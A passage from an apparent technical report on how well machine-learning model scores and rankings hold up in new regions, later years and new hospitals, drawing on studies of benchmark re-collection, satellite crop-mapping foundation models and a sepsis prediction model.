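After 30 clean patches, a defect could still affect nearly 10% of the map's patches. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would have to check about 300 patches and find them all clean. Even then, the limit applies to the map as a whole. A random sample of 30 patches has only a 26% chance of including any from a country that covers 1% of the map, so a team that cares about that country has to draw extra patches there.

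## Do model rankings hold in new places and later years?

A team choosing between models sometimes only needs to know which one is best. If every candidate loses ten points in a new country, the one with the highest score on a random split is still the best choice there, so the inflated scores do little harm. Many researchers think this is roughly what happens, but others have found cases where models with higher scores on familiar data did worse elsewhere.

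Let S be a model's score on the random split and G the drop from that score to its score in use. Model A is better than model B in use if

S(A) − S(B) > G(A) − G(B)

Two models keep their ranking when their scores drop by similar amounts, even if the drops are large. In WorldCereal's cropland tests, the two CatBoost systems swapped ranks in the held-out year because one's score fell while the other's rose.

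### New photographs from the same source

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell a lot but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new accuracy (in percent) well:

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

A model that was five points ahead on the original ImageNet test was therefore about 5.6 points ahead on the new one. Of the 15 models in Recht and colleagues' main results, none moved more than three places in the ranking. The biggest changes were among models with nearly equal scores. PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first. They were 0.4 points apart on the original test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

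The team also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test. Paid workers had judged which photographs showed a given object, and the team varied how many had to agree before a photograph could be included. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test in the hardest version and 2.1 points higher in the easiest, although all the photographs had correct labels. In every version, a straight line fitted the relationship between models' original and new scores well. So a fairly small decision about which photographs to include changed average accuracy by about 14 points but largely preserved the order of the models.

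This shift was mild because the new ImageNet photographs came from the same website as the originals and from about the same years, so the result is weaker evidence about a model used on another continent.

### The probit scale

The line fits better if both accuracies are first put on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Going from 84% to 98% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 84%, which makes sense because a model at 84% has few errors left to fix. The line is

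Φ⁻¹(new) = u · Φ⁻¹(original) + v

The offset v is the new score, on this scale, of a model that gets 50% on the original test. It is negative when the new test is harder for such a model. The slope u measures how much of the difference between models carries over to the new test. Any positive slope preserves the models' order, a slope of zero would give them all the same score in the new place, and a negative slope would reverse their order.

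Suppose u is 1 and v is −0.4. A model with 90% on the original test then gets 81% on the new one, and a model with 70% gets 55%. The better model loses 9 points and the worse one loses 15, although both fall by the same 0.4 on the probit scale.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a single level of skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

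Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

For an original test set 1 and a new test set 2, this gives

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Harder images make the offset negative, and images that vary more in difficulty make the slope smaller. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that one number describes each model, which means the same images are hard for every model and the ranking can't change. Describing a model that has memorised streets and one that hasn't would take at least two numbers each, one for familiar streets and one for new ones.

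Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, derive a similar line from other assumptions. In their example, a model separates two classes whose inputs have normally distributed noise. The new population multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the classes by an amount β in a random direction. The accuracies of linear classifiers then lie close to a line with slope α/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a given classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

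(β / γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

where σ is the original noise and d is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, this limit is about 32 times smaller than with 100, because a random direction in so many dimensions has almost no overlap with whatever the classifier relies on.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose a shift that breaks the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. A new region may also break it by chance, if it lacks a cue that some of the models learned.

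### Later years, new cameras and a new hospital

Miller and colleagues also tested whether the line appears outside re-collected benchmarks. They trained many kinds of models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and scored each on familiar and shifted data. R-squared here measures how well the line predicts scores on the shifted data, using the probit scale.

| Shifted test | Models | R-squared |
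|---|---|---|
| Another re-collected version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Land use from satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals at new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animals at new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The land-use test is the most relevant to maps. The models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013. Miller and colleagues tested them on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. A ranking from the earlier years would have been a good guide to the ranking in the later ones. However, the training data included all the regions, so this did not test the models on unseen ones.

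A high R-squared can also hide changes among the leading models. The 162 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a line easy to see, but a team usually has to choose between a few good ones. Suppose the shifted scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and the models' deviations from the line are normally distributed and unrelated. The chance that two models finish in the opposite order from the one the line predicts is then:

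| R-squared | Line predicts a 1-point lead | Line predicts a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.984 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 0.881 | 42% | 15% |
| 0.536 | 46% | 30% |

Even with the excellent fit for land use, a one-point lead would be quite uncertain. With the worst fit in the table, a five-point lead would disappear almost a third of the time.

Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Some of it may come from the test set, since images from the same hospital resemble each other and a model can get large groups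 of them wrong together. Scores from familiar hospitals would have been almost no help in choosing between these models for the new hospital.

### Benchmarks as rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in general on the grounds that model rankings are often stable. Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused public test sets for years in ways that statisticians warned against, yet the field advanced. Hardt's explanation is that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. On this view, a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of the models, and people who read the scores as measurements are misusing the benchmark.

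Hardt's most striking evidence is *ImageNot* (2024), which introduced a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Every model in that experiment could learn from the new data, so the experiment compares model designs. The result should reassure a team that will collect local labels and retrain. It is much weaker evidence for a team that has no local labels and wants to use an already trained model in a new country, because a well-designed model can still have learned the wrong things from the original data.

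Hardt changes the argument for language models. A weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test, and nobody outside the developer knows what that data contained. Hardt proposes training every model further on the same task examples before testing it.

Benchmarks that combine many tasks have another problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Adding weaker models can change which model leads. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each task. A leads B by 2 points to 1. Now add two weaker models that beat A on the third task but lose to A on the other two and to B on all three. A then has 6 points and B has 7, so B leads although neither A nor B has changed. By October 2026 Hardt considered AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants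 AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Cues that stop working

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets where models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower on shifted data. They compared a more varied set of models than earlier studies did. They object in particular to the common practice of training many models and keeping only those with the best scores on familiar data. If doing well on shifted data requires giving up some accuracy on familiar data, researchers who follow this practice discard the best models for shifted data before testing them on it, and so will never find the inverse relation.

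Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model can score well by looking for the tube, but it may then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in the data have already been treated with a chest tube. Model T relies on the tubes and detects 95% of the cases with one but only 40% of those without. Model L uses the appearance of the lung and detects 80% of both. On a random split, T detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% of the cases, four points more than L. Among untreated patients, L detects twice as many cases as T. L ranks higher overall once fewer than about 73% of the cases have a tube, so it might be the better choice even at a hospital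 where most cases have been treated.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports a deliberately extreme experiment in which models classified handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the answer in training. In one of the three held-out settings, the relation between colour and answer was reversed. When models were chosen by their scores on the training settings, all the existing methods got only about 10% right in the reversed setting, which is worse than guessing. Their accuracy did not collapse in the other two settings.

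Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that much of the evidence for stable rankings comes from the choice of benchmark. If the chest tubes are as common in the new hospital as in the old ones, a model that relies on them does no worse there, and a line will appear. They derive the conditions under which a test can reveal that a model relies on an unreliable cue, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still had the line. They conclude that these benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model avoids such cues, and recommend using benchmarks without the line.

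This is a good reason not to assume the line always holds, but it doesn't show how often rankings change in use. Benchmarks selected because they lack the line will naturally have unstable rankings, and the popular benchmarks aren't a random sample of new places and years either. A particular team needs to judge whether some cue in its own data is likely to weaken or reverse where it will use the model.

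### Reversals inside an average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals within benchmarks where models that are more accurate on familiar data are generally also more accurate on shifted data. In their chest X-ray test, 1,800 models learned from four collections of images to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the shifted data was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86.

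They then used an optimiser to find the test images that would make this correlation as negative as possible. On the resulting 55,000 images, 77% of the test set, the correlation was −0.60. To check that this did not depend on the particular models used, they chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. It stayed negative when the two groups had different kinds of neural network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard images or bad labels alone do not explain the reversal.

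Models with better scores on familiar data tended to do worse on 55,000 of the test images, about three-quarters of the total, but better on the test as a whole. For this to happen, their gains in score on the remaining 16,000 images must have been more than three times as large as their losses on the 55,000. The models probably differed only modestly on the larger group.

The result is also hard to use because an optimiser chose the images. A hospital would need to know whether its patients resemble those in the 55,000 images, but the published differences between these images and the full test set are small. For example, 68% of the chosen images have a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full test set. The size of the reversed group also varied a lot between datasets. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest group with a clearly negative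 correlation was only 6% of the images.

### Photographs from around the world

Differences between places can also grow while rankings stay stable. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) used two large collections of photographs contributed by people around the world. Progress on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much improvement on standard robustness tests as on these photographs, and the best models had gaps between regions nearly three times as large as before.

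These figures don't show that the models' ranking changed. Suppose an old model gets 70% right in one region and 65% in another, and a new model gets 88% and 74%. The new model is the better choice in both regions, but accuracy rose by 18 points in the first and only 9 in the second, so the gap between regions grew from 5 points to 14. The ranking alone doesn't show this difference.

### When the order is likely to change

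Close scores are the most obvious sign that a ranking may not hold. Noise alone can erase a small lead, and models that tie on familiar data may score far apart on data from new places or later years. In the malware tests, Drebin and DeepDrebin were 0.01 apart in cross-validation and 0.11 apart on later years. A held-out test on such data is therefore most useful when the familiar scores are nearly equal.

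Rankings are also less reliable when some models memorise more than others. Removing the overlap between training and test streets did not change the order of the four driving models, but DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.5 points to 4.2. The same change would have reversed a lead of less than 2.3 points. Flexible models' scores often drop more than those of simple models. In the Alaskan sparrow surveys, a nearest-neighbour model did better than two linear models on random folds, but the linear models had much lower error in the new park.

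*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training labels contain errors and the inputs include many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. A model that fits every wrong label has to use the irrelevant features to do so. Those features may do little harm on familiar data but cause many errors once their values shift. This could plausibly happen with crop maps, because crop labels often contain errors and satellite records have many inputs, but the proof covers only linear classifiers.

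The linear relation between scores on familiar and shifted data may also depend on how a model was trained. At the new camera locations, the relation differed between models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch, so a ranking within either group is more reliable than one across both. On the land-use images, both groups followed the same line.

### Choosing a model and deciding whether to use it

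Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use. In Tanzania, fine-tuned Presto beat both CatBoost systems at finding cropland, but its F1 was only 0.442. A ministry might reasonably prefer Presto and still decide that none of the maps are good enough to publish.

If the line is known, it can help with this decision too. For CIFAR-10, it predicts that a new model scoring 95% on the original test will score about 88% on the new one. But Recht and colleagues could fit that line only after labeling new photographs and testing many models on them. A team with no labels from the target country may guess that the models' order will hold, but it doesn't know the slope or the offset.

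Choosing between two models takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either. Suppose two cropland maps differ over 10% of a district. Exactly one map is right at every point where they differ, so a team can sample only from that 10%. If it checks 100 random points there and finds map A right at 62, the 95% interval for A's share is about 52% to 72%, and A is probably the better map. Its accuracy over the whole district is higher by an estimated 0.10 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 2.4 percentage points. A random sample of the whole district would need about 1,000 points to include 100 where the maps differ.

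Those 100 points don't show how accurate either map is in the other 90% of the district, where the maps agree but could both be wrong. To find out whether map A is accurate enough to use, the team has to sample there too.

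## Does pretraining on global data close the gap?

Teams would need far fewer local labels if a model could learn most of its task from unlabelled images. Satellites photograph the world's farmland every few days, and many of the images are free. Developers of geospatial foundation models pretrain on large archives of these images, often by hiding parts of them and training the model to fill in the missing parts. A model that does this well has probably learned general patterns, such as how fields turn green and ripen. Others then fine-tune it with labels from one country and hope it also works in countries where they have none. In the WorldCereal crop-type tests, pretraining raised Presto's score in held-out countries, but the score still dropped almost as much between the random split and those countries as it did without pretraining.

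### Held-out labels and held-out images

When a team holds out a country's labels, the pretraining archive may still contain images of the same fields. This is fine if the team wants to map a country without labels, because a future user's model can also learn from images of that country. But holding out only the 2021 labels doesn't show how well a model pretrained on images up to 2024 would map a future season, because the model has already processed images from 2021. Some models also take existing land-cover maps as input, which come close to being labels.

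Few papers describe their pretraining data well enough for anyone to check the overlap. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on these models and their predecessors. The 126 papers that name their pretraining data use 87 datasets in total, and 94 of those papers use a combination that no other paper uses. Many of the datasets come from the same satellites, but readers can't tell from the papers which scenes the datasets share.

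López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar (2026) were stricter in *ANALEMMA*. They built a benchmark from six datasets and excluded any model whose documented pretraining data includes a sample from them, even an unlabelled one. This ruled out AnySat. They kept OlmoEarth v1.3, although its developers had used validation scores on one of the six datasets to choose between designs. Its results on that dataset may therefore be slightly too high.

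To measure the effect of overlap directly, a team would have to pretrain the same model twice, once with images of the test region and once without, and compare the two versions on the same fields.

### A crop model at 37 sites

Many users download a finished model and run it somewhere new. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*. The crop model builds on Prithvi-EO-2.0, from the same family as the flood model that this team ran on 19 floods. Developers pretrained Prithvi-EO-2.0 on images from around the world, but the crop labels for fine-tuning were about 5,000 samples from the United States. The crop model takes satellite images from three dates and sorts each 30-metre pixel into one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest.

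The team ran the model unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its output with existing crop and land-cover maps. They then merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other".

| Region | Sites | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy with merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.646 | 0.336 | 0.666 |
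| South America | 7 | 0.552 | 0.188 | 0.663 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.457 | 0.162 | 0.649 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.402 | 0.245 | 0.442 |

Mean accuracy was 0.24 lower in Europe than in the United States. The drops in Canada and South America almost disappear when pairs of classes are merged (last column), which suggests a different explanation for them. Merging can't lower accuracy, and the team chose the pairs from the model's mistakes at these same sites, so some improvement was guaranteed. But accuracy rose by 0.192 in Canada and only 0.020 in the United States. Some of the Canadian drop may come from differences in how the classes are defined, since a wooded bog could reasonably count as either forest or wetland. In Europe, merging raised accuracy by only 0.040.

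Accuracy also varied a lot between sites within each region. The model was right on 56% of pixels at a site in eastern France but only 46% at one in Texas.

### The right place at the wrong time

At eight sites, the team could hold the place fixed and change only the dates. They ran the model once with three images that suited the local growing season and once with three that did not, and compared both maps with the same reference map. They also recorded the model's average confidence. To get the confidence for a pixel, the model gives each class c a score z(c) and converts the scores into probabilities:

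p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over all 13 classes. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

| Site | Accuracy, in season | Accuracy, off season | Confidence, in season | Confidence, off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.844 | 0.359 | 0.846 | 0.760 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.761 | 0.102 | 0.779 | 0.565 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.658 | 0.635 |
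| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.455 | 0.229 | 0.568 | 0.524 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.690 | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.619 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.642 | 0.477 | 0.666 | 0.606 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.430 | 0.187 | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.562 | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.560 |
| Average | 0.634 | 0.360 | 0.684 | 0.610 |

Accuracy fell by 0.27 on average, while confidence fell by only 0.07. At Kearney, confidence matched accuracy almost exactly in season but was 0.40 too high off season, when 51% of the map was both wrong and labeled with a confidence of at least 0.5. The class "other" grew from under 1% of the map to 39%, and almost none of it was correct, although its average confidence was 0.77.

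The formula helps explain this because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the 13 known classes, so they can't show that an image is unlike anything in training. If the model happens to score one class much higher than the rest for an unfamiliar image, its confidence is high.

The loss was concentrated in crops. Off season, F1 for crop classes fell to 12–19% of its in-season value, while classes such as open water and built-up land kept 66–93%. Open water looks much the same all year, but the model tells crops apart by how they change over the season, and corn and soybean fields can both be bare soil in winter.

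Mistimed images can therefore lower accuracy by as much as the whole difference between the United States and Europe. When a model does badly in a new country, part of the cause may be image dates that don't suit local farming. Users can fix this without labels by consulting a crop calendar. Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the drop between continents to timing, but their experiment doesn't measure how much. Most of their European images already ran from spring to autumn, and even with well-timed images the Romanian site reached only 0.43. Timing probably explains part of the European drop, but perhaps not most of it.

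Accuracy also depended on the spacing of the images. In tests at 20 sites, accuracy within the growing season averaged 0.597 with images about 75 days apart and 0.489 with images 15 days apart. A ministry that wants a map halfway through the season may have to accept the lower accuracy.

The team also looked for a better warning sign than confidence. They ran the model 20 times while randomly switching off 10% of the signals in its final part, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They then averaged the probabilities over the runs and calculated the entropy:

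H = −Σ p̄(c) · log p̄(c)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. It was higher off season at all eight sites, so the team recommends measures like it over ordinary confidence. But average confidence also moved in the right direction at all eight sites, so the evidence for preferring entropy is weaker than it may seem.

Entropy would also be hard to use as a warning. Kearney's off-season map had an entropy of 0.76, lower than that of six of the eight in-season maps. A user could see the increase only by comparing the map with a well-timed one of the same place, and a user who had that map would not need the warning.

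### AlphaEarth outside its training region

Each AlphaEarth embedding covers a whole calendar year, so users can't choose the wrong dates. AlphaEarth's developers pretrained the model on about three billion images from roughly five million places around the world, along with data on climate, elevation and gravity. In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings with conventional features for predicting average crop yields by county. To make the conventional features, they fitted a smooth seasonal curve to each satellite band and used the curve's shape. In the American tests, they also included monthly temperature and rainfall. The table shows R-squared for random forests.

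| Crop and test | AlphaEarth | Conventional features |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, held-out year | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Soybean, held-out year | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Corn, trained in eastern Corn Belt, tested in western | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Corn, trained in western, tested in eastern | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Soybean, trained in eastern, tested in western | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybean, trained in western, tested in eastern | 0.39 | 0.59 |
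| Soybean, trained in United States, tested in Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

A team that tested only on held-out years would have slightly preferred AlphaEarth. But in Argentina, AlphaEarth's squared errors were more than three times as large as those from predicting the Argentine average for every county. The conventional features did much better, but still not well. Their R-squared was 0.27 over all six years combined and ranged from −0.29 to 0.30 in individual years.

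AlphaEarth covers nearly all of the world's land, and Ma and colleagues used embeddings made from images of Argentina in the years they were predicting, so a shortage of images can't explain the failure. The model was trained on American yields but not Argentine ones, and what it learned did not apply in Argentina.

AlphaEarth's embeddings may carry too much information about location. When Ma and colleagues plotted them for the Corn Belt, the eastern and western counties formed separate groups that overlapped only near the boundary. Ma and colleagues suggest that the elevation, gravity and geolocated Wikipedia articles in the pretraining data may tie the embeddings to particular places.

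*Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AlphaEarth embeddings carry information about location, using 284 European solar farms, which look similar wherever they stand. The farther apart two farms were, the more their embeddings tended to differ, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.29 for the raw satellite bands. A simple model could predict a farm's location from its embedding with an average error of 180 km, compared with 1,350 km for random guesses. However, 81% of the farms were in Spain, and the result doesn't show that the yield models relied on location.

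If they did, they failed in much the same way as the lizard model, which used climate as a stand-in for location.

AlphaEarth transferred better when Ma and colleagues used it to detect cover crops, which farmers grow between harvests to protect the soil. A model trained on AlphaEarth features in the eastern Corn Belt classified 88% of fields correctly in the western Corn Belt, against 84% for one trained on conventional features. When the models were trained in the west and tested in the east, the AlphaEarth model was slightly less accurate than the conventional one.

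### From the United States to India

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification*, found that the best choice of features depends on how far from its training area a model is used. They compared the embeddings with several simpler sets of features, including the height and timing of a yearly wave fitted to the satellite data. When they held out one of five American counties at a time, macro F1 averaged 0.34 for the embeddings and 0.22 to 0.27 for the simpler features.

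The yearly wave did better than the embeddings when models were tested on a different continent, reversing the earlier order. The team trained models on American fields and tested them on fields in northern India, using maize, rice and wheat, the three crops in both datasets. The yearly wave scored 0.493 and the embeddings 0.326. When the models were trained on the Indian fields and tested on the American ones, the scores were 0.389 and 0.198. Combining the embeddings with the simpler features did not reliably help.

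Even 0.493 is not a good score for three crops, and 0.326 is close to useless. Wheat makes up about 83% of the Indian fields with these crops, so a model that labelled every field as wheat would score 0.30 if the test used all of those fields.

Besides location, the data from the two continents differ in field size and in the crops mapped. All the American fields were larger than five hectares, while half the Indian ones were smaller than 0.15 hectares, or about 15 pixels. In India the researchers also mapped winter crops, which grow from about October to March, so an embedding for a calendar year splits their growing season in two.

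### Maize in five African countries

In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) compared testing on random folds with testing on held-out countries, using 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The study used three sets of features: conventional satellite and rainfall measurements, embeddings from Prithvi-EO-1.0, and embeddings from ViT-Base, an image model pretrained on ordinary photographs. Adjei tried each set with three methods, including ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. The scores are R-squared values.

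| Features | Method | Random folds | Held-out country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Ridge | 0.191 | −0.093 | 0.284 |
| Conventional | Random forest | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.362 |
| Conventional | XGBoost | 0.291 | −0.068 | 0.359 |
| Prithvi | Ridge | 0.180 | −0.027 | 0.207 |
| Prithvi | Random forest | 0.294 | −0.068 | 0.362 |
| Prithvi | XGBoost | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.360 |
| ViT-Base | Ridge | 0.169 | −0.036 | 0.205 |
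| ViT-Base | Random forest | 0.211 | −0.042 | 0.253 |
| ViT-Base | XGBoost | 0.219 | −0.040 | 0.259 |

The gaps range from 0.205 to 0.362. (Adjei's text gives a maximum of 0.384, a misprint for 0.284.) All nine combinations scored below zero in held-out countries, so they all did worse than predicting the overall average yield for every field.

The random folds mixed fields from all five countries, although Adjei calls the scores on them within-country results. Average yields range from about 1.3 tonnes per hectare in Nigeria to 4.0 in Rwanda, and differences between the country averages account for 27% of the total variance. A model that predicted only the average yield of each field's country would therefore score about 0.27. The best of the nine combinations scored 0.30, so they may have learned little about why one field yields more than another in the same country.

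When a country is held out, the model cannot learn its average yield. Always predicting the average of the other four countries would give an R-squared of about −0.14. All nine combinations scored higher than that, so some of what they learned did transfer between countries. Adjei concludes that the main obstacle is the difference in yields between countries, not the choice of features, and suggests adjusting for each country's yield level. Official statistics could supply a national average without any field labels, but this would not help a model rank the fields within a country.

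The study is a weak test of global pretraining. According to Adjei, Prithvi-EO-1.0 was pretrained on images of the United States. Adjei also left the model's weights unchanged and gave it one summary image per season, although it was designed for a series of images. The Nigerian yields were averages for administrative areas, and Adjei assigned each average to its area's central point. But leaving Nigeria out lowered the conventional features' scores further, to between −0.14 and −0.28. With only five countries, small differences between the feature sets mean little.

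Results from Prithvi-EO-2.0, which was pretrained on global images, suggest that global data may help close the gap. At the 37 sites that Kolluru and colleagues tested, it was more accurate than the older version by 0.055 in the United States and 0.105 in Europe. If global pretraining helps, the improvement should be larger outside the United States, as it was here. But the new version is also six times larger, so the improvement may not come from the extra images.

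### Fewer labels instead of none

The case for pretraining is stronger when a team has a few local labels. López-Cifuentes and colleagues compared foundation models with ordinary models trained from scratch on monthly satellite images of the same places. The table shows results for the latest version of TESSERA, a model that processes every radar and optical image of a pixel over a year. The scores are percentages, and the metric differs between rows.

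| Task | Few labels: TESSERA | Few labels: from scratch | Most labels: TESSERA | Most labels: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree types in Germany | 61.1 | 38.7 | 76.0 | 69.5 |
| Crops in Austria | 71.2 | 60.3 | 84.2 | 81.1 |
| Crops in France | 28.9 | 22.1 | 66.7 | 62.6 |

"Few" means 1% of the training labels, and "most" means all of them, except in Austria, where it means 30%. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, raising scores by as much as 22 points. In a second Austrian test, which involved mapping at 10-metre resolution, TESSERA with 10% of the labels did at least as well as the model trained from scratch with all of them. In France, TESSERA needed all the labels to do so.

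However, TESSERA did unusually well for a foundation model. The model trained from scratch ranked above every foundation model overall except the three versions of TESSERA and OlmoEarth v1.3. The benchmark may also favour TESSERA, because its developers had used five of the six datasets in their own evaluation. TESSERA did not come first on the sixth dataset, which is from South Sudan.

### How far to trust published comparisons

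Choosing a foundation model from published results, without testing the candidates, is risky because papers can report very different scores for the same model. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently with the same method. The scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases and by at least 10 points in 18. One model's score for mapping cashew plantations was 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

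Most of the papers' scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. Some of this agreement may come from copying, because papers often reuse scores from earlier ones without saying so. Language models extracted most of the data for the audit, and people checked disagreements and samples, so a few of the counts may be slightly off.

López-Cifuentes and colleagues traced some of these differences to choices that papers leave unclear. The documentation for one Austrian crop dataset describes two ways to split the fields. One assigns individual fields to training or testing, so training and test fields are interspersed. The other divides the area into strips and reserves one for testing. The published code includes only the first method, although the documentation prescribes strips for the mapping task.

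The team scored the same models on both splits, with 30% of the labels. Scores were about 7 to 23.5 points higher when the fields were mixed, and three pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. The best two models were only 2.8 points apart, so it would not make sense to compare results from papers that used different splits.

Leakage between neighbouring fields probably caused part of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. The mixed split also puts the smallest fields into training first, which leaves larger fields for the test, and these are usually easier to map.

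The way a score is calculated can change it more than the choice of model does. On the French crop dataset, the usual score is IoU averaged over the crops. A team can calculate it once from all the test pixels together, or calculate it for each image and average the results. For the same predictions, the two methods gave scores up to 15.6 points apart, while the best two models were 1.5 points apart.

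The comparisons by Ma, Goyal and Adjei avoid most of these problems because each team tested all its feature sets on the same examples. A team choosing a model for a new country can do the same by testing every candidate on one split that holds out whole regions and uses images from dates that suit the local season.

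## How well do held-out tests predict performance after deployment?

A test on a held-out region or year is closer to real use than a random split, but it is still a substitute for measuring performance after deployment. The test labels come only from places where someone collected them, and they are older than the predictions people will rely on. To find out how well the test predicts performance after deployment, someone has to score the model again in use.

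An ideal study would test one model on a random split, on a held-out hospital, region or year, and in use. None of the medical studies below does all three. Most compare a developer's own figure with a later one, so they are better evidence about published scores in general than about held-out tests. Hospitals supply most of the evidence because they record what happens to their patients, but even in hospitals many researchers rely on old records. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found that seven relied on such records.

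### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

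Part of that gap comes from how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could score well on Epic's test by detecting that treatment had begun, much as the X-ray model detected chest tubes. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

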